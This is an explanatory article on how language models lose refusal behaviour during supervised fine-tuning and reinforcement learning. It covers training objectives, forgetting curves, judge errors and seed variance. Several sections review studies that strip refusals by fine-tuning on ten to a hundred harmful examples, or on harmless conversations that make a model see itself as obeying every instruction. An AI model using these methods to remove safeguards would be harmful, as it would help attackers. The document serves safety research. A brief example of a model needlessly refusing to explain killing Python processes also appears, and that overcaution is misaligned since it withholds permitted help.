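# How Language Models Lose Safety Behaviour During Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning, Step by Step

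## Safety training and how later training can undo it

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. It comes after the model has learned language from a very large body of text, and more training usually follows it. For example, a developer may train the model further to improve its mathematics or coding, or a customer of a fine-tuning service may upload examples of a particular job to get a copy of the model adapted to that job. This further training can weaken the model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) showed this for models fine-tuned on school mathematics, sentiment classification and code.

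### From a pretrained model to an aligned one

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by drawing one token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities are determined by the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which pretraining adjusts until the model predicts the next token well across web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given a question about the capital of France continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

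The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate fixed example answers to requests. When a request is harmful, the example answer is usually a refusal. Safety examples are a small part of the data. The recipe for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 2.1 million SFT examples, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) puts about 60,000 of them, just under 3%, in two safety data sets, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix.

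Many developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For a harmful request, the preferred answer would typically be the refusal. The DPO loss compares the model with a frozen reference copy, normally the model from the start of this stage, and falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops more. Lambert notes that this can happen in practice and that the effect on other behaviour is not well understood.

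In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own answers rather than from examples. Each answer gets a reward, and the update makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In the older form, RL from human feedback, a second network trained on people's choices between answers gives the reward, so it can favour a well-judged refusal. In the newer form, RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and gives 1 or 0, for example by testing whether the model's sum of the primes below 20 is 77. OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, went through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its RL data consisted of mathematics problems and prompts with constraints that a program can check. The RL stage therefore gave the model no practice in refusing.

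An aligned model has been through such training and now follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The term describes observable behaviour. Alssum and colleagues expect an aligned model to comply with ordinary prompts and to give harmful ones a safe response, often a refusal and sometimes a redirection. Both requirements matter equally, because a model can also refuse harmless requests. Claude 2.1, a 2023 model from Anthropic, once declined to explain how to "kill" the Python processes on a server, saying that it should not recommend harming processes.

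A model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 base model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, and that the figure was 3.0% after SFT. The base model had not been trained to refuse, so much of its output for the other 61% of requests was probably aimless continuation that happened to be harmless. The refusal rate (the share of test requests that the model declines) and the harmful-response rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) therefore need to be measured separately.

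### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

Every one of these stages changes the weights in the same way. A loss $L$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on a small batch of examples. The gradient of the loss, $\nabla L$, gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. One training step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

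Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

An epoch is one pass through the whole data set. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the SFT mixture for OLMo 2 holds 939,344 prompts. The developers used 256 prompts per batch, so one epoch takes about 3,700 steps. According to Lambert, ordinary SFT runs for one or two epochs, while RL with verifiable rewards runs for hundreds or thousands over a much smaller set of problems. Comparing SFT and RL after one epoch is therefore not very informative.

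A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during training. Researchers who save checkpoints often can test each one to find the step at which refusal began to fall, but the last checkpoint alone shows only that it fell.

### The two training objectives

Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D$ for the collection of training prompts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. For SFT, with $\pi_{\text{data}}$ standing for the source of the example answers, the loss is

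$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Minimizing this loss makes the model more likely to write the answer that the data set supplies for each prompt. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many prompt-answer pairs drawn from the data set. Because of the logarithm, the examples least like the model's own writing have the strongest effect on training. An answer that the model already gives half the time adds only 0.69 to the loss, while one that it gives one time in a thousand adds 6.9.

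For RL the loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model answers the prompt itself, and training makes that answer more likely if it did better than the model's other attempts and less likely if it did worse. The advantage, $A$, measures how much better or worse it did. GRPO, the RL algorithm in many of the experiments on forgetting, computes it by sampling a group of answers to one prompt, subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the model tries a sum four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.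 Many developers therefore pick problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

Shenfeld and colleagues single out two differences between these formulas. The first is that RL can push probability away from bad answers, which SFT never does directly. The second is that SFT trains on answers from an outside source, while RL trains on-policy, meaning on answers sampled from the current model. (In practice, several updates often reuse one batch of answers, so the data lag slightly behind the model.) For example, if an answer has a probability of one in a thousand, SFT trains on it as soon as it appears in the data, but RL samples it only about once in a thousand tries, so nearly all RL updates reweight answers the model already writes.

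### KL divergence

To say how far training has moved a model, researchers need a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities. The usual one is KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they part. It is not a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Take a single harmful prompt and only two possible outcomes, refusing and answering. Let $P$ be an aligned model that refuses with probability 0.99, and $Q$ the same model after further training, now refusing with probability 0.5. With natural logarithms,

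$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.50} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.50} \approx 0.64$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.50\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.99} + 0.50\,\ln\frac{0.50}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

Both numbers measure the same change in the model, but the second is two and a half times the first. The first sum weights each outcome by how often the old model produced it, so answering, which was rare before, contributes very little. The second sum weights each outcome by how often the new model produces it, so answering, now fifty times as likely as it was, dominates. Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift in the first direction, from the starting model to the trained one, on the prompts of the new task.

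KL divergence also describes the two objectives. The SFT loss equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant, so SFT minimises the divergence from the data to the model, often called forward KL. The model pays heavily for any example answer that it considers improbable. RL with a penalty for straying from a reference model minimises the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$. The target $\pi_\star$ is the reference model's own distribution, with each probability scaled up or down according to the reward:

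$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Answers that the model never writes add nothing to this divergence.

The contrast between forward and reverse KL supports only limited conclusions, because the two methods also have different targets. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward text someone else wrote, while RL moves it toward a version of the starting model reweighted toward higher reward. RL is also equivalent to minimising reverse KL only when it includes the KL penalty. Lambert reports that many recent reasoning models drop this penalty, and Shenfeld and colleagues left it out of their own runs.

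### Catastrophic forgetting, and why refusal is an odd case

Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks lose old skills while learning new ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. They then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually. The network's rapid loss came to be known as catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference.

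Training on new data can damage old behaviour because a neural network stores everything it can do in one set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one case to another, but it also means that an update on new data changes weights the old behaviour depends on. If the update points in the same direction as the gradient of the old task's loss, that loss rises, and nothing in the training measures the increase. The order of training matters a great deal. McCloskey and Cohen found this interference when a network learned two sets of material one after the other, but not when it learned both together.

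Refusal fits this pattern, except that the sums with a two closely resembled the sums with a one, and even shared 1+2 and 2+1 with them, whereas later training on mathematics or code seldom contains a harmful request. Such training neither contradicts the model's refusals nor reinforces them. Under SFT, the loss is an average over the training prompts, so a model's loss on algebra does not rise when it begins to answer dangerous questions. Under RL with verifiable rewards, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, and even the KL penalty, where developers keep it, applies only to the training prompts. Refusal can therefore drift a long way without any correction. The drift may also be towards compliance, since nearly every example in an ordinary data set shows a request followed by compliance.

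Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour even when the example answers are correct and harmless. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a very simple classifier, SFT fits the style of the demonstrations as well as their content, and that fitting the style can change decisions the model used to get right. RL avoids this interference in the same setting, but the proof covers only single-token answers and idealised gradients, conditions much simpler than a chatbot's. Harmful examples conflict directly with the safety training, as Alssum and colleagues point out, so they cause more than forgetting.

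Researchers disagree about whether a behaviour lost in this way is still present in the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that new training overwrites the weights that encoded the old task, and that only retraining can bring it back. In older work, French describes a test called savings, which measures how long a network takes to relearn what it seems to have lost. Networks that scored nothing on the old material often relearned it very quickly, which suggests that much of it was still there, although later work found cases where it was not.

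*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on just 10 harmful examples damaged the specific internal signals that refusal depends on, and argues that generic catastrophic forgetting therefore does not fully explain the loss of refusal. Another possibility is that safety training makes only a small change, which later training easily overrides. Two findings point to this. One, known as shallow safety alignment, is that safety training mainly alters the first few tokens of a response. The other comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), in which researchers restored safe behaviour to a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been stripped out, then lost it again by fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when none was harmful. They suggest that the further training overrode a small update, but did not test this.

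Experiments need to establish how many training steps it takes for a model to stop refusing, and whether SFT and RL still differ once both have taught the new task equally well. They also need to show whether the lost behaviour is erased or overridden, which cannot be determined from the speed of the loss alone. A fast loss would be expected if later training overrides a thin layer of safety training, but McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot the addition it had learned just as abruptly. Fast recovery is better evidence of overriding, provided that relearning to refuse takes clearly less training than the original safety training did.

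## How forgetting is measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

A forgetting curve plots an earlier behaviour, here refusal, against the number of training steps on something new. To make one, researchers test an aligned model, train it on the new data, and save checkpoints along the way. They give every checkpoint the same harmful and harmless requests. A judge, which may be a person or a program, labels each answer, and the share of refusals at each checkpoint is one point on the curve. If the prompts, the judge and the settings for generating answers stay fixed, only the weights differ between points.

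The spacing of the checkpoints matters because refusal can disappear very early. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on 100 examples from a harmful data set and a set of dialogue summaries, and recorded the most likely first word of each model's reply to harmful requests. Before training, that word was "I", as in "I cannot", on every request for two of the models and on about 85% for the third. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 switched to "Sure" within 10 to 15 steps, and Llama 2 took 20 to 25. The next section describes a run in which refusal vanished in six steps.

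At eight examples per step, one pass through 100 examples takes 13 steps, so saving one checkpoint per epoch would miss most of the collapse. Five epochs take about 63 steps, and a better schedule would save more often early on, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 63. Commercial fine-tuning services may not allow this. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's service for five-epoch runs, and the service kept only the last three checkpoints, the earliest from step 1,371.

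Hu and colleagues also used a measure they could compute at every step, because it needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer. For a harmful prompt, they subtract the model's raw score (its logit) for "Sure" as the first token from its score for "I". In their runs, this difference fell as harmful answers began to appear. It covers only the opening of a reply, so it can track changes between full tests but cannot replace them.

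### Refusal rate, harmful-response rate and refusal erosion

Let $B$ be a set of harmful prompts and $\theta$ the weights of a checkpoint. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, define the refusal rate as

$$R_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\{\theta \text{ refuses } x\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if not. Refusal erosion is the drop across a training stage:

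$$E_B = R_B(\theta_{\text{before}}) - R_B(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose one model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 80%, and another's falls from 85% to 75%. The first has eroded by 19 points and the second by 10, but someone who tested only the final models would wrongly conclude that the first is more robust, because it still refuses more. Comparing erosion is fair only between models that start at similar refusal rates, since a model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points.

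The harmful-response rate counts harmful help instead of refusals. With $n$ prompts and $K$ sampled answers to each,

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik})$$

where $h$ is 1 if the judge finds that answer $y_{ik}$ gives real help with harmful request $x_i$. Sampling several answers matters because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, as Fraser and colleagues saw with one hateful request.

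Reasoning models write out their thinking before a final answer, and they may give harmful instructions in that reasoning and then refuse in the answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* therefore reports separate judgments of the reasoning and the answer. It also gives the rate at which the models produced a final answer, because a missing answer is not a refusal.

Harmless prompts are the control, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. XSTest, a common test set, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses XSTest's structurally matched pairs to isolate needless refusal. The formula for $R$ also applies here, with harmless prompts in place of harmful ones.

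Some studies merge the two kinds of mistake into one score. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) weights needless refusals by 250/450 and full compliance with harmful prompts by 200/450. This is a poor measure of forgetting because a fall in one kind of mistake can cancel out a rise in the other. A model that refuses 40% of the safe prompts and answers none of the harmful ones scores 22%. If further training makes it answer every safe prompt and half of the harmful ones, it still scores 22%.

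### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. Lu and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if any of ten patterns, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", appears in its first 300 characters. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. In their experiment it agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99% of answers, but the models all had one billion weights and were trained on the same refusal examples. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* rejects phrase rules because they handle three kinds of answer badly: refusals without a stock phrase, answers that open with a warning and then comply, and partial help.

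Phrase lists can also go wrong in both directions. Hu and colleagues' list includes "do not", so harmful instructions with a line such as "do not inhale the fumes" would count as a refusal. Any answer without a listed phrase counts as harmful, even if it is useless. After fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 toxic conversations, Llama 3.1 answered 16% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the average was 1.31. If the other 84% all scored 1, the 16% averaged only about 2.9, close to the grade for borderline answers, which suggests that many of them did not fully comply.

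A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled answers to classify new ones. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared one of these, Llama Guard 3, with two human raters on 97 answers. It matched the raters' shared verdict on 94.8%, and all five of its errors were safe answers that it labelled harmful. Another classifier, ShieldGemma, failed to flag 10 answers that the raters considered harmful. Replacing one classifier with the other could therefore raise or lower a whole forgetting curve even if the model being tested stayed the same.

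A general-purpose language model can also classify answers by following written instructions, which allows finer labels. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o sorted answers to harmless requests into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and a partial refusal counted as half a refusal. A human check of 250 answers found two disagreements, both over whether a refusal was partial or full.

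Answers to harmful requests are harder to judge. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a language-model judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 answers. The judge missed 3 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 43 harmless ones as harmful. All 43 opened with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested a legitimate alternative. The researchers attributed the errors to the judge treating the topic of the text as a sign of harm.

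An error of this kind shifts the curve and also makes its rise look smaller. The 43 false alarms came from 314 harmless answers, or 14%, and the 3 misses from 186 harmful ones, or 2%. With those error rates, a model that never gave harmful help would appear to give it 14% of the time, and a model that gave it half the time would appear to give it 56% of the time, so a true rise of 50 points would be measured as 42.

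A judge error rate that changes between checkpoints would be worse than a constant one, because it would distort the shape of the forgetting curve as well as its height. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge that works well on the first checkpoint may work less well on the last. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested language-model judges against human labels on answers to adversarial prompts, across different attacks and target models. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they substantially overstated how often attacks succeeded. Plain harmful requests, which most forgetting studies use, are probably easier to judge. Still, hand-labelling a sample of answers from an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the judge's errors had changed.

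Judges also disagree about what counts as harmful. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) gave the same answers to seven judges and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means no more than chance. Much of the disagreement was systematic, between judges that score how far an answer complies and classifiers that check it against a list of harm categories. If one study reports a harmful-response rate of 30% and another reports 20%, the difference may therefore come entirely from the judges they used.

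### Equal success on the new task

A training method that barely changes a model will barely damage it. With a small enough learning rate, SFT would preserve every refusal and teach the model nothing, so researchers have to compare two methods at the same level of success on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, define two quantities for this. Write $A(\pi, T)$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $T$, with $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the trained one. The gain on the new task is

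$$\Delta_g = A(\pi_{\text{new}}, T) - A(\pi_0, T)$$

and the loss on $M$ other tasks $T'_1,\dots,T'_M$ is

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[A(\pi_0, T'_j) - A(\pi_{\text{new}}, T'_j)\big]$$

The average in the second formula can hide a loss of refusal. Chen and colleagues train on one of three tasks and test on five sets: the other two tasks, a mathematics set and two safety sets. If a model lost 30 points on one safety set and nothing elsewhere, $\Delta_d$ would be 6 points, so a study of refusal needs to report the safety sets separately.

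Matching two runs exactly is difficult, so Shenfeld and colleagues compare families of runs. They train dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and plot each by its accuracy on the new task and on old ones. A run is on the Pareto frontier if no other run does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. For SFT and RL separately, they keep every run within two accuracy points of the frontier and fit a curve through them. They then compare the two curves at the same new-task accuracy.

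The number of settings tried for each method also affects the result, because adding runs can improve a frontier but never worsen it. Shenfeld and colleagues list settings that allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. This difference favours SFT, so it cannot explain their finding that RL forgets less. The same approach can be used for refusal by plotting the refusal rate against new-task accuracy. Training steps are a poor basis for comparing SFT and RL, since one SFT step may use 8 examples while an RL step may use hundreds of sampled answers.

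### Sampling error, seeds and settings

A refusal rate measured on a few hundred prompts is an estimate. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ independent prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured rate. With 330 prompts and a measured rate of 10%, this gives 3.2 points either way. The uncertainty in the difference between two such rates is larger, about 4.6 points, if the prompts differ. Giving both checkpoints the same prompts usually narrows it, because researchers can then count how many individual prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

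The formula fails at the start of a forgetting curve, where an aligned model may give no harmful answers. For zero out of 100, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval, which *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses, runs from 0 to 3.7%.

Testing on more prompts does not remove the randomness of training. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 five times, with different seeds, on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 examples that teach the model a new identity. The harmful-response rate averaged 75%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points. Sampling 100 test prompts would by itself produce a standard deviation of only about 4 points, so most of the spread came from training. The 95% interval for the average is about 14 points either way with five seeds, and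 would be about 29 with three seeds and the same spread.

Fraser and colleagues studied this instability by fine-tuning two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general instruction sets, Dolly and Alpaca. They used 14,624 question-answer pairs from each set, with safety-related questions removed. They trained each of the four combinations for five epochs with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. They got another 50 by fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Every checkpoint answered the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 kinds of harm. The judge was a version of Mistral 7B that the benchmark's creators had trained on 2,640 hand-labelled answers.

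The harmful-response rate rose in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. Across five epochs and two sampling settings, the widest gap between seeds was for Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, where the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied when the same weights were tested repeatedly, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

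The sampling setting tested was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The Llama models gave somewhat more harmful answers at 0.7 than at 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. But the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have found the opposite. Mistral showed no clear difference. Fraser and colleagues also cite earlier work in which benchmark scores changed with the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins.

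Fine-tuning Llama on its own answers raised its harmful-response rate much less than fine-tuning it on the data sets' answers. One epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions even lowered the rate. Both kinds of run used the same questions and training method, so the content or format of the data sets' answers must account for most of the damage.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to Meta's and Mistral's pretrained versions, which weakens the results as evidence about refusal. If the pretrained models were used, they had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise may come from their learning to answer questions at all. The finding about seeds does not depend on this, although the spread might differ in size for an aligned model.

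A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how bad an answer is. When prompted for insults to use against a relative, the fine-tuned Llama produced a harmless remark about the economy, and the fine-tuned Mistral produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance, while Perspective API, Google's tool for rating toxic text, scored them 0.04 and 0.90 out of 1. Fraser and colleagues therefore recommend rating the severity of answers as well as counting them, repeating runs with several seeds, and changing one variable at a time. For example, changing the size of the data set while keeping the number of epochs the same also changes the number of training steps.

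When the researchers tried to repeat the experiment on a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, it gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning than before. OpenAI's log listed a safety evaluation of the new model, and the researchers suspect that the company applied further safeguards during or after training. A curve from such a service therefore measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and any added safeguards.

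### What such a study costs

In a small fine-tuning experiment, testing takes much more computation than training. Testing three seeds at 12 checkpoints each, with 1,000 prompts and 300 tokens per answer, generates 10.8 million tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of 300 tokens for five epochs uses 150,000 training tokens, or 450,000 for three seeds. A training token takes roughly three times the computation of a generated one, because the model also has to compute gradients, so testing takes about eight times as much computation as training. A language-model judge must also process all 10.8 million tokens. Lu and colleagues reduce this by stopping each answer at 64 tokens, which would cut the total here to 2.3 million but miss any harmful help that comes later.

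In RL, by contrast, training uses more tokens than testing, because the model generates its own training data. Chen and colleagues train on 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, with five answers to each, for two epochs. At 300 tokens per answer, one run generates 30 to 39 million tokens and then trains on them. Frequent tests add little to that total, but the sweep needed for a fair comparison multiplies it. In the RL runs of Shenfeld and colleagues, a single batch of 8 prompts with 64 answers each would contain about 154,000 tokens at the same answer length, as many as the entire harmful fine-tuning run above.

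Changing what a model learns in pretraining to see how that affects forgetting takes far more compute. Lu and colleagues trained six versions of a model on 500 million tokens each, starting from a partly pretrained public checkpoint.

| Work | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 examples, one seed | 150,000 |
| Testing 12 checkpoints for each of three seeds | 10.8 million |
| One small RL run, with 300-token answers | 30 to 39 million |
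| Extra pretraining for six versions (Lu and colleagues) | 3 billion |
| Pretraining up to their starting checkpoint | 49 billion |
| The full pretraining run of that model | about 4 trillion |

The table understates some differences, because processing a token takes more compute in a larger model, and Lu and colleagues used a small one. Few groups can pay for their own pretraining, so many rely on checkpoints released by developers of open models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints, each with seven billion weights. All of them came from the ends of training stages, so they were too widely spaced to give a forgetting curve.

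## Supervised fine-tuning on a few harmful examples

To find out how little training it takes to remove refusal, researchers fine-tune an aligned model on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then test it on different harmful requests. If the model complies with those too, its general behaviour has changed and it has not just memorised a few answers.

Fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples gives an upper bound on how many such examples it takes to remove refusal. If ten were enough, that model needs at most ten. The experiment cannot show what happens in ordinary use, because customers' training data rarely contain harmful requests and almost never pair them with helpful answers. A model that stops refusing harmful requests after ten harmful examples might still refuse them after thousands of algebra examples.

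### The early runs, 2023 and 2024

In an early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now several generations old: Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They trained for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 examples from a data set of people trying to provoke harmful answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

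| Harmful-response rate | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 cents. On Llama 2, with ten examples per batch, it took five training steps. Fifty examples took 25 steps and a hundred took 50. Because the amount of data and the length of training rose together, we can't tell from the table which of them limited the ten-example run to 50%. Going from 50 examples to 100, and so from 25 steps to 50, made no difference, so refusal had already fallen as far as it was going to.

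Qi and colleagues contrast these numbers with the thousands or millions of examples used in safety training, and suggest that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". The contrast is weaker than it looks, because it compares the amount of data developers used, which may be far more than they needed, with the least an attacker needs. An aligned model also gives harmful answers a very low probability, and improbable answers have the strongest effect under the SFT loss, so each harmful example changes the model much more than an ordinary one. Fine-tuning on such examples could therefore remove a behaviour quickly, however the model stored it.

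Fine-tuning can also weaken safety behaviour when the examples contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations, free of toxic or sensitive words, that taught the model to see itself as an agent that obeys every instruction. For Llama 2, the ten examples made up one batch, so each epoch was a single step. Its harmful-response rate was 54.2% after three steps, 72.1% after five and 68.2% after ten. GPT-3.5's rate rose more slowly at first, reaching 7.3% after three epochs and 87.3% after ten. The test prompts used the same framing as the training conversations, so these figures may overstate the change under other prompts.

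Adding refusals to the training data reduced the loss of safety behaviour but did not prevent it. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate reached 91.8%. Adding 10 harmful requests paired with refusals lowered the rate to 72.1%, and adding 100 lowered it to 23.0%.

These runs measured only the final models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tracked the loss of safety behaviour during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same 100 harmful examples in batches of 64, and tested it every two steps on the 330 instructions, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The last row of the table gives the odds, meaning the number of harmful answers for each answer that was not harmful.

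| Training steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate | 1.5% | 22.4% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| Odds of a harmful answer | 0.015 | 0.29 | 3.2 | 7.3 |

The rate of harmful answers rose by about 10 percentage points per step in the first two steps, 27 per step in the next two and 6 per step in the last two. Over the same intervals, the odds of a harmful answer grew about 19-fold, 11-fold and a little over twofold. The first factor is rough because the starting rate amounts to only about five prompts out of 330. At step 2 the model still gave no harmful answer to 78% of the requests, but almost half of the total increase in log-odds had already happened. This is what one would expect if training weakened the preference for refusing on all prompts at once. The rate changes only when a prompt switches from refusal to compliance, and most prompts switched at around the same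 time.

So the sudden drop between steps 2 and 4 is not good evidence that something inside the model broke at that moment, though four points are too few to rule it out.

Step counts are also a poor way to compare this run with the five-step run of 2023. With 100 examples in batches of 64, each epoch takes two steps, so by step 6 the model had seen every example three times, or about 300 examples in all. The five-step run had processed 50, at a higher learning rate.

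After six steps, the rate of harmful answers was close to its final value. When Qi and colleagues repeated the 100-example fine-tuning three times, the final rate averaged 88.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. In Google's Gemma 1.1, which also has 7 billion weights, the rate rose from 1.8% to 81.6%. The Llama model changed most in the first few tokens of its answers, which a later section discusses.

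### Newer and larger models

*RefusalGuard* fine-tuned five newer models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 14 billion weights, on ten synthetic harmful examples. It used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then gave harmful answers to 70.5% of the requests in AdvBench, 69.0% in DirectHarm4 and 75.0% in JailbreakBench, three common sets of harmful prompts. Across all five models and three sets, the rate ranged from 67.5% to 79.0%. The larger Gemma and Qwen models had rates about three points lower than the smaller models in their families, but Fraser and colleagues found a nine-point difference between two seeds of one model.

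The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate add up to 100% in these results, so the refusal rate is not an independent measurement. The results also do not show that Llama 3.1 is weaker than Llama 2, whose harmful-response rate was 50% after ten examples, because the examples, prompts, judge and training method all differed.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. The study fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful examples each, with three seeds per model. It measured refusal with a list of phrases plus a check that the answer was coherent, and measured harm separately with Llama Guard 3. The two measures disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, mostly because an answer contained no refusal phrase but was still safe. The table gives ranges across seeds on AdvBench, with models listed roughly from oldest to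 newest.

| Model | Weights trained | Refusal before | Refusal after | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | all | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0% | 63–97% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | all | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 92–99% |
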